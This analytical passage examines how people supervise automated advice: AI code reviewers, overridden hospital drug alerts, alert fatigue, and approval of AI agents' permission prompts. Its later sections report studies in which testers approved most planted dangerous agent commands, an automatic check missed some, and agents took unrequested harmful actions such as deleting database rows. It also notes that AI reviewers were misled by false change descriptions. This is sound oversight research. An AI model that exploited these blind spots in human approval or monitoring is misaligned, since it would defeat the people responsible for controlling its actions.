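The closest engineering experiment is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024). The researchers planted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine professional developers then wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers had no automated review. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, a language model of that time. In the third, they started from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automated. Developers could delete, change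 or add comments before submitting.

| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and their comments clustered on the places it had pointed to. With its help, they reported more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted issues, which two independent developers rated as the most serious. They did not save time either, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

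GPT-4's review already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from it added few of the others. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the list biased their search. If the list had been a random selection of the issues, and these developers had searched for the rest as well as those working alone, they would have found half of the remaining 58% and reached about 71%. But GPT-4 may have listed mainly the easy issues, which developers would have found anyway. In that case, we would expect a total of 50% even if the list didn't impair their search. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether developers with GPT-4's list missed specific unlisted issues that developers working alone found.

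The line counts support the researchers' conclusion only weakly, because the number of lines covered per review did not differ significantly. Developers with the complete list also kept searching. They received four issues on average and submitted 9.6, so they added between five and six of their own. The sample was also small, and by the study's regression, GPT-4's review could have halved or doubled the odds that a developer found a planted issue.

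No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this comparison with a current model. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, still cite the 2024 result as a reason for caution. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people reviewing code, but it tested the effect of labelling the code as AI-written, not how people treat lines that an AI reviewer did not flag.

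The finding about time may already be out of date. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%, but Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in which the average time to close a pull request rose. Even where reviews get faster, the saving is hard to interpret without a count of missed defects, because engineers may be searching more efficiently or skipping the lines the assistant didn't comment on.

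Records of real projects suggest that automation shifts reviewers' attention, but they do not isolate the effect of AI. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of six open-source projects, reviewers' attention shifted towards production code after the projects adopted a service that can run tests automatically. That is a reason not to blame AI for changes that older tools began. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects now leave fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, including on changes with no trace of AI. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments on each pull request after projects adopted Copilot's reviewer. The extra work may have gone to the lines with comments.

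### What a better reviewer changes

AI code reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer in February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time, and the best one in July 2026 did so 71.9% of the time. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on a company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the project.

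Suppose the AI misses a share *m* of the bugs, the engineer finds a share *h* of those it missed, and the engineer acts on every correct comment. The share that reaches users is then

*m* × (1 − *h*)

With the February reviewer, *m* is 0.523, so about 26% of bugs escape if the engineer finds half of the remaining ones. With the July reviewer, *m* is 0.281, and 14% escape if the engineer searches as well as before. The engineer could become much less attentive with the July reviewer and still ship fewer bugs than with the February one, as long as their own detection rate stayed above about 7%.

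The calculation counts every bug equally, which probably makes the better reviewer look safer than it is. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that they could recognise only by reasoning about distant parts of the code. A team most needs an attentive person for bugs that span the code like this, such as a payment service failing because of an assumption in another team's code. Engineers who judge the reviewer by the many simple bugs it catches will trust it too much to catch these harder ones.

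People also miss a larger share of problems when the problems are rarer. *The message matters*, a study of CAD and rare cancers, cites a long series of experiments that found this effect. If engineers fix what an AI reviewer finds before they search for bugs themselves, a better reviewer makes the remaining bugs rarer. The engineers could then miss a larger share of those bugs, even if they don't consciously rely on the reviewer.

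Breast screening offers the best evidence on whether the gain outweighs the loss in practice. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two people. With AI, readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their workload fell by 44%. One would expect harm from omission errors to appear as more cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a result that rules out a large increase but not a small one. Readers may still have overlooked more of the cancers that the AI missed, if its other detections made up for them.

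### Whether a second reviewer solves the problem

A second, independent reviewer could catch what the engineer and the first reviewer overlook. In British breast screening, two people already read each mammogram. HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* describes an analysis of past scans from five screening services in which AI replaced the second person. The detection rate rose from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women. Because the scans were old, the AI's output could not have influenced the first reader.

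A second reviewer helps more when it misses different things from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when they always miss the same bugs. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared 210 cancers AI missed with 154 people missed. The types of lesion were similar, but 26% of the cancers people missed were very visible in retrospect, compared with 17% of those the AI missed. Software seems well suited to catching such lapses of attention.

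Yang and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much human and AI misses overlap in code review. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so the bugs that people miss are also harder for the AI. If human reviewers miss half of all bugs, adding this AI would cut the undetected share from 50% to about 18%, compared with 14% if its misses were unrelated to theirs. The true overlap could be greater, because the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

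A second AI reviewer is likely to add less than a person would. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several agents improved bug detection by only 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Prompting a single agent to explore further improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Agents also sometimes treated a misleading description of the change or a misleading code comment as accurate. If a coding agent based a change on a false assumption and repeated it in the description, two AI reviewers could both miss the error and give the engineer clean reviews.

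Even a human reviewer is no longer independent after seeing the other review. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were supposed to consult CAD after looking for themselves, but many apparently let it influence their judgement. A team that shows a colleague the AI's comments from the start nominally has two reviewers, but the colleague may overlook the same problems as the AI.

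## How often people click past warnings and approval requests

Software can also flag a problem correctly but fail to prevent it because the user dismisses the warning. Hospital software logs these dismissals, called overrides, so researchers have plenty of data on them. The 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* report override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United States that looked only at drug interaction alerts, the rates ranged from 55% to 98%.

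A hospital's override rate depends partly on which alerts the researchers count. The 46.2% comes from work by Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). The 46.2% covers six kinds of alert. The same clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts.

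### Recent hospital data

Override rates remain high in newer data. Prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, also warn staff about unusual settings. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, found that staff at 90 institutions overrode 96.4% of the warnings they could dismiss. Staff still reprogrammed the pump after about 136,000 of these warnings, but the records don't show how many of those changes prevented harm. The researchers work for the manufacturer Baxter, and their data end in 2020.

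In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined the Mayo Clinic's interruptive alerts, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Of about 1,500 different alerts, eleven produced nearly half of all overrides. Users overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time.

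*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024, and physicians still issued 67% of them, some after a revision. The rate depended heavily on how hard the software made it to continue, ranging from 99% after a simple reminder to 3% when the software required a change.

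A single rule also raised the overall share of flagged prescriptions that this hospital stopped. In April 2024 its pharmacists revised the dose limits for a nasal spray in children. The old rule had flagged two to four prescriptions a month, and the new one flagged 3,022 in May. Physicians withdrew most of the prescriptions it flagged, and the hospital's overall share rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Without these prescriptions, the share for the whole year would have been 24% instead of 33%. A manager who watched only the overall share could easily have concluded that the physicians had become more careful.

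### How many overrides were justified

To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers first write criteria for each kind of alert, using guidelines and published research. For example, overriding an allergy alert may count as appropriate if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, then apply the criteria to each patient's record.

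Nanji and colleagues did this for the Boston inpatients and, in an earlier study, for outpatients. Other researchers later did it in six of the Boston hospital's intensive care units. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

| Alert | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% | Not studied |
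| Drug allergy | 97% | 92% | 83% |
| Hospital's preferred drug available | 83% | 57% | Not studied |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 12% | 82% |
| Drug unsuitable at the patient's age | 26% | 39% | 14% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 2% | 12% | 88% |

Reviewers judged about 60% of the inpatient overrides appropriate, 53% of the outpatient ones and 82% of those in intensive care. These shares differed greatly between kinds of alert, and the override rate is a poor guide to those differences. Boston's inpatient clinicians overrode 82% of allergy alerts and 68% of interaction alerts. Multiplying each rate by the share of overrides judged inappropriate gives about 3 wrongly overridden alerts per 100 allergy alerts and about 26 per 100 interaction alerts.

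The share of appropriate overrides can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often clinicians override alerts. In intensive care, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the age alerts. Reviewers judged 3 of the 21 overrides they examined appropriate, which amounts to about 2 wrong overrides per 100 alerts.

How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to, can depend heavily on the software. When the Boston hospital used a system it had built and tuned itself, clinicians in intensive care overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and reviewers found 27% of those overrides appropriate. After the hospital bought a commercial system, clinicians overrode 97% of kidney alerts, and reviewers found 88% of those overrides appropriate. The new system had added alerts about potassium and magnesium that the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

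Reviewers' standards also affect how many overrides are judged appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices in 2009–2011, the same years as Nanji and colleagues' outpatient study. Clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts in both studies, but reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate in the first and only 12% in Nanji and colleagues' study. The 68% is especially surprising because the researchers had sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Different samples or criteria probably explain the gap. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied that study's criteria consistently.

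Only five of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* looked for harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who looked for injuries did not know how their colleagues had judged the overrides, which makes the comparison more trustworthy. But 52 of the 56 injuries were only possible, and most were heart trace changes that signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. In the most serious case, a clinician overrode an interaction alert for a patient whose heart trace was already abnormal. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later, and the reviewers considered the drugs a possible cause.

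### Why a high override rate can be reasonable

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 safe orders. Physicians then see 108 alerts, of which 9 are right. A physician who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss the other 99, an override rate of 92%.

| Physician | Override rate | Flagged dangerous orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
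| Judges every alert correctly | 92% | 9 of 9 |
| Dismisses 92% of alerts at random | 92% | Fewer than 1 of 9, on average |
| Dismisses every alert | 100% | 0 of 9 |

The override rate cannot distinguish the best physician in this table from one who pays no attention to the alerts at all.

If *d* is the share of orders that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous orders that the software flags, and *f* the share of safe orders that it flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

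*s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*))

In the example, the share of alerts that are right is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. Catching the one dangerous order in ten that the system misses would raise it only to 9.2%, while halving the false alerts would raise it to 15.4%. False alerts matter more because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. If dangerous orders were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of alerts would be right, and a physician who judged every alert correctly would override more than 99% of them.

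These numbers are invented, but real alerts can be just as unreliable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so this figure is not typical.

The same study shows a risk in low override rates. Physicians did not override 182 of the 382 alerts. Only 28 of the 382 were relevant, so at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant. A physician who changes a sound prescription because of an irrelevant alert has made a commission error, but the hospital counts the alert as accepted in its statistics.

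### How fatigue differs from irrelevance

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention to warnings after they have received many that did not matter. It differs from irrelevance, which is a fault in the alerts themselves. A physician who dismisses 99 false alerts and acts on 9 true ones shows no sign of fatigue. A fatigued physician also dismisses some of the true ones because, after so many false ones, the physician expects alerts to be unimportant.

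Clinicians override many alerts simply because they are irrelevant. A Mayo Clinic alert telling clinicians to verify the list of drugs that a patient took before admission appeared about 300,000 times in six months, and users overrode it 99% of the time. The clinic's experts found that it often reached physicians who had opened the list before the pharmacists finished their part of the job. Even a well-rested physician seeing this alert for the first time would have dismissed it. Other alerts that users nearly always dismissed existed mainly to satisfy regulators. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of the burden that hospital software places on nurses, warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or inattention.

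Ray, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) that alert fatigue is a likelier explanation for overrides when people override all kinds of alert at similar rates. They point out that the rates differed among Nanji and colleagues' outpatient clinicians, who overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts but 60% of interaction alerts. Reviewers thought the clinicians were usually wrong to override the interaction alerts. The clinicians may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts may have explained it badly. If so, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer alerts, and cutting alerts could remove some that patients need.

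The Alabama allergy overrides look more like habit. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of that. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it, which is good cause to distrust the override reasons that hospitals collect.

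Many of the overrides in the Alabama figure were also of irrelevant alerts. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and only about 10% of alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. Many of the remaining alerts may have been false for other reasons, since clinicians often record side effects such as nausea as allergies. Staff at this hospital overrode 81.3% of interruptive alerts overall, so they did not dismiss everything. Researchers would have to review the overrides in which the danger was real to find out how much harm habit did.

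If irrelevant alerts wear people down, clinicians who receive more alerts should accept a smaller share of them. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, found that acceptance did fall as the number of alerts per clinician rose, but two studies of alert frequency had contradictory results. Most of this evidence is also observational. Clinicians who see the most alerts may write more of the routine orders that trigger false ones, so they would dismiss more alerts even if they weren't fatigued.

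Researchers have rarely measured alert fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues searched for systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians and found 22 that reported a relevant measurement. Only one gave a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts, which is a suspected cause of fatigue and could be high even when clinicians are paying attention. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

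Ray and colleagues propose a better measure. A hospital would first establish how often its clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, whether by accepting or overriding them, and then look for a lasting decline that other causes, such as a busy season, don't explain. This would separate the two problems, because a system that produced irrelevant alerts from the first day would have a high override rate but no decline in appropriate responses. They have not yet tested the idea, and it requires someone to judge responses repeatedly over a long period.

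### What the approval rate hides

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is higher than most override rates for hospital alerts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A high approval rate is not enough to establish reflexive approval, because permission prompts, unlike drug alerts, appear even when nothing suggests danger. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused every dangerous action and no others would approve 99.9% of prompts. On that assumption, most of the actual refusals must be for reasons besides danger, such as wanting the job done differently.

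Users reject far more when Claude Code presents a plan, turning down 39% of them. Anthropic reads this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be right, because a plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language. But a plan also gives users much more to disagree with. An engineer may reject one because it leaves out a feature or touches too many files, and asking for changes is a normal part of planning. The 39% rate is evidence that users don't approve every plan they are shown, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

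Many users have stopped some of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. These choices are better evidence of impatience than the approval rate is, though switching off prompts for harmless commands can be sensible. The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see, so the share of all the agent's actions that go ahead without a refusal must be higher.

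### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how well people judge permission prompts, researchers need to know the right answer to at least one of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

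The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automatic check, which blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts are detailed enough to work out how the testers' decisions and the check's overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

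Blocking every command that either the tester or the check flagged would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the check allowed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocks safe commands. By the formula for drug alerts, if one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the check wrongly blocked 1% of safe ones, about 92% of its blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the 13.6% could include some people who were quick to refuse anything unfamiliar.

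Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is close to what Ray and colleagues want to measure, because refusing was clearly the appropriate response and testers did it less often as they saw more prompts. It is some of the most direct evidence of something like alert fatigue in people who use AI agents.

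Still, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early, before many prompts could have tired them. Some may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work with agents, and others may not have read the prompts or understood the commands. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts might have kept the share who didn't approve the command near 17%, which is still very poor protection.

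The decline could also have other causes. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than tracking each person's attention over time. Testers who approved quickly and carelessly may have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. Time spent working could also tire people, regardless of how many prompts they answered.

With more than a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether engineers at work behave like these testers. The testers were not working on their own code, and a destructive command could not harm anything they cared about. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer connected to a company's live database has much more reason to look closely. But people who know they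 are being evaluated often try harder than usual, so the testers could have been more careful than engineers are in their ordinary work. Anthropic also sells the product and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. Outside researchers could check the result by repeating the experiment with engineers working on their own projects.

### Finding out who is right

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This setting was more realistic than the experiment, but the comparison was not controlled. Users chose their own mode, so those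 who approved manually may have been doing riskier work, and flagged sessions are not typical. The percentages also count sessions, so they don't show what share of dangerous prompts people approved.

A team that wants to measure how well its engineers judge an agent's requests could use either method. Planting commands is more practical when dangerous ones are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 prompts to find one that the engineer should have refused. But a small team would learn little from a single round of planting. If 20 engineers each saw one planted command and each had a 13.6% chance of stopping it, the number who stopped it could easily be anywhere from none to six. The team would need to repeat the exercise over months, and engineers who know that some prompts are tests may start to read all of them more carefully.

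Later audits work better for review comments, because real bugs are much more common than catastrophic commands. A colleague could randomly sample the comments that engineers dismissed and judge whether each identified a real fault. The sample should also include accepted comments, or the audit will miss cases where an engineer rewrote sound code because of a mistaken comment.

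## Interrupting, blocking or leaving a note

When clinicians dismiss most warnings, a hospital can improve the warnings or make them harder to dismiss. Some types of warning require more of the user than others.

| Form | What the user has to do | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | The user may never see it | The user can ignore it at no cost |
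| Interruptive alert | Respond, sometimes with a reason, before going on | The user sees it but can override it | The user loses a few seconds, or follows it |
| Hard stop | Change course or get someone else's permission | The user can hardly make the mistake | The user cannot promptly do the right thing |

In software engineering, a comment from an AI reviewer is usually a passive notice, and a permission prompt is an interruptive alert. A rule that prevents anyone from merging code without a colleague's approval is a hard stop.

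### Whether interruption makes people act

The cleanest comparison of interruptive and passive advice comes from a trial covering 958 hospital stays by patients with weakened hearts. In both groups, software recommended an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart failure drug that many of these patients go without. The advice either interrupted the physician or stayed in the background, depending on whether the patient's record number was odd or even. In the interruptive group, 79.6% of patients left hospital on the drug or a close substitute, compared with 74.2% in the passive group. The difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

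That gain of 5.4 percentage points took roughly 260 interruptions for each additional patient who went home on the drug (the median of 14 alerts per stay divided by 0.054). Physicians responded to only 1.7% of the interruptive alerts. They responded at least once in 40.6% of stays with interruptions and 13.1% of stays without them, but much of the increase came from physicians entering reasons for not giving the drug.

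Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, found a far larger difference. They ran their study in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that did not screen every patient for suicide risk. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate reached 2%, the record system suggested an assessment in one of two ways, chosen at random. Either a window opened in front of the clinician, or the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over them.

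Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits (42%) with the window and 12 of 307 (4%) with the panel. Only 63 of the 121 decisions with the window led to a documented assessment, compared with 11 of the 12 with the panel. Some clinicians may have agreed just to close the window, while others may have assessed the patient without recording it. Similarly, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, cite an analysis that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where the prescriber had overridden an alert by promising to monitor the patient.

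Even counting only documented assessments, the window did much better than the side panel, with 22% of visits against 4%. A year earlier, with no prompt, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of comparable patients. The side panel therefore seems not to have increased assessments, though its 4% may be somewhat too low because the count appears to leave out clinicians who assessed a patient without interacting with the panel. Neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the next 30 days, so the trial cannot show whether the assessments helped anyone.

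Passive notices did poorly in other studies too. Lo, Matheny and Seger (2009), in *Impact of non-interruptive medication laboratory monitoring alerts in ambulatory care*, found that reminders requiring no response did not increase recommended laboratory tests. Pevnick, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A Retrospective Analysis of Interruptive versus Non-interruptive Clinical Decision Support*, followed 42 emergency physicians at a hospital that changed its alert for patients needing isolation for an infection from interruptive to passive. The physicians identified 24% of these patients with the interruptive version and 14% with the passive one.

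Physicians who had never used the interruptive version identified only 7%. The interruptions may have taught the others what to look for. If so, a team could interrupt newcomers for a while and then switch to notices. But Pevnick and colleagues compared different periods and different physicians, and those who had never used the interruptive version may have had less experience.

### Advice on request

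A tool that gives advice only on request doesn't interrupt the user. Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008) compared this approach with automatic alerts in *A randomized trial of ... on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support*, which involved 28 primary care physicians and 3,449 of their patients. Half of the physicians saw drug alerts automatically, and the rest saw them only when they requested a review.

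| | Automatic alerts | Alerts on request |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems the software identified | 6,505 | 4,445 |
| Problems the physician saw | 668 (10.3%) | 41 (0.9%) |
| Prescriptions the physician revised | 81 | 31 |
| Revisions as a share of problems seen | 12% | 76% |
| Revisions as a share of all problems | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Physicians rarely asked for a review, but when they did, they usually acted on it, presumably because they already had a doubt. Automatic alerts showed physicians a far larger share of the problems, but the share of all problems that they corrected less than doubled. Physicians in both groups did not see most of the problems, probably in part because each physician could choose how severe a problem had to be to trigger an alert. By the end of the trial, the automatic group had fewer duplicate prescriptions, but the groups did not differ in prescribing problems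 overall.

An engineer who runs an AI reviewer only on changes that seem risky is in the same position as the second group. The advice will often be useful, but it won't cover the changes that the engineer wrongly considers safe.

### When the user has seen the warning and disagrees

Alerts that interrupt clinicians are not always more effective than passive ones. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested alerts for physicians who ordered an anti-inflammatory painkiller for patients on warfarin, a combination that can cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a commercial passive alert or a custom one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the passive alerts (154 of 560) and 25% of the custom ones (114 of 464).

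Requiring a response therefore worked no better than the passive notice. A modest effect in either direction is still possible, since the confidence interval for the custom alert runs from about 15% to 35%.

Forcing a response may have worked for suicide screening and not for the painkiller alert because the neurologists were probably not thinking about screening, and the window brought it to their attention. The painkiller alert warned against an order that the physician had just written. A physician who reads such a warning and disagrees with it can click past a window as easily as ignore a message. If that explanation is right, interruption helps with advice that people would otherwise overlook but does little to change their minds. The trials differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

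It would also mean that an extra click on a permission prompt achieves little when the engineer has read the command and considers it harmless. Requiring a click could matter a great deal for a warning that would otherwise sit in a log nobody opens.

### A block that changed prescribing

Another trial, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, made it much harder for clinicians to disagree with an alert. The alert concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. At two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either a nearly hard stop or standard practice. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

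Clinicians gave that response to 57.2% of the alerts with the block (111 of 194) and to 13.5% without it (20 of 148). None of the other alerts compared here changed prescribing nearly as much. But the trial, which began in August 2006, ended ahead of schedule in February 2007 because four patients who needed treatment immediately got it late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

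If the clinicians with the block had behaved like the others, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. The block prevented about 85 risky combinations and caused four important delays, or one delay for every 21 combinations. With only four delays, the true ratio could be from about one in 8 to one in 80. If fewer than one in 21 of the prevented combinations would have caused harm as serious as a delay, the block did more harm than good. The trial's main outcome was what clinicians ordered, so it can't show whether that was the case.

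That outcome also made the block look better than it was, because a physician who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic counted as having responded in the desired way. Researchers who looked only at the 57.2% would have concluded that the block worked.

### How a block turns a wrong alert into harm

Suppose a patient on warfarin has a dangerous infection, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for it, and the physician plans to check the patient's clotting every day. The rule accounts only for the interaction between the two drugs. An interruptive alert would delay the physician by a few seconds. A block would stop the order from reaching the pharmacy, and the physician would have to find somebody with the authority to release it, explain the case and wait. The infection would get worse in the meantime, so the software's error would harm the patient even though the physician had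 recognised it.

Whether a block is worth this risk depends on how often its alerts are right. Suppose users would override every alert of some kind if they could. Let *p* be the share of these alerts that are right, *b* the harm that a correct block prevents and *h* the harm that a mistaken one causes. The block does more good than harm only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

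If a mistaken block is as serious as the mistake a correct block prevents, more than half of the alerts have to be right for blocking to be justified. If only 8.3% are right, as in the earlier example of dangerous drug orders, the prevented mistake must be at least 11 times as serious as a mistaken block. If users already heed most of the correct alerts, blocking prevents fewer additional mistakes, so the requirement is stricter.

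Blocking is easy to justify for some rules. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that stopped physicians from repeating any of more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless they phoned the laboratory. Physicians phoned in only 3% of cases, and the system avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the physicians' time. Blocking suits this rule because software can reliably tell whether someone has already ordered a test, most repeat tests can wait, and one call gets an urgent test through. The low call rate does not prove that the other 97% of repeat tests were unnecessary, because some physicians may have wanted the test but not thought it worth a phone call.

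The wider evidence on hard stops covers their benefits better than their harms. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises Yale researchers' review of 32 articles. Four of the studies compared hard stops with alerts that users could override by giving a reason, and three favoured the hard stop. No study compared how often the two caused adverse events.

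People also find ways around a block, which can corrupt the data that later advice depends on. At one hospital in the review, the software required clinicians to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some stopped using the template. In another study, staff seem to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. Physicians who had to complete a pain assessment often did so in the fastest way, even when this left contradictory entries in the record.

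### Severity and timing

One compromise is to block only the gravest dangers, interrupt for serious ones and leave a note about the rest. Hospital staff in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* favoured a similar approach. They wanted alerts to interrupt more when the problem was more critical, and to take into account what the clinician was doing at the time.

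There is little evidence that severity tiers work. Hussain and colleagues cite one study in which tiers increased compliance, but when they compared designs across 39 articles, tiers did not clearly raise the share of advice that prescribers accepted. Neither did requiring prescribers to give reasons or offering shortcuts to the usual correction. One possible explanation is that a severity label shows how bad the danger would be if it were real, which is little help to a physician who doubts that it is. An alert can concern a lethal danger and still be false nearly every time, as with the Alabama allergy alerts, which prescribers dismissed almost regardless of how serious the recorded reaction was.

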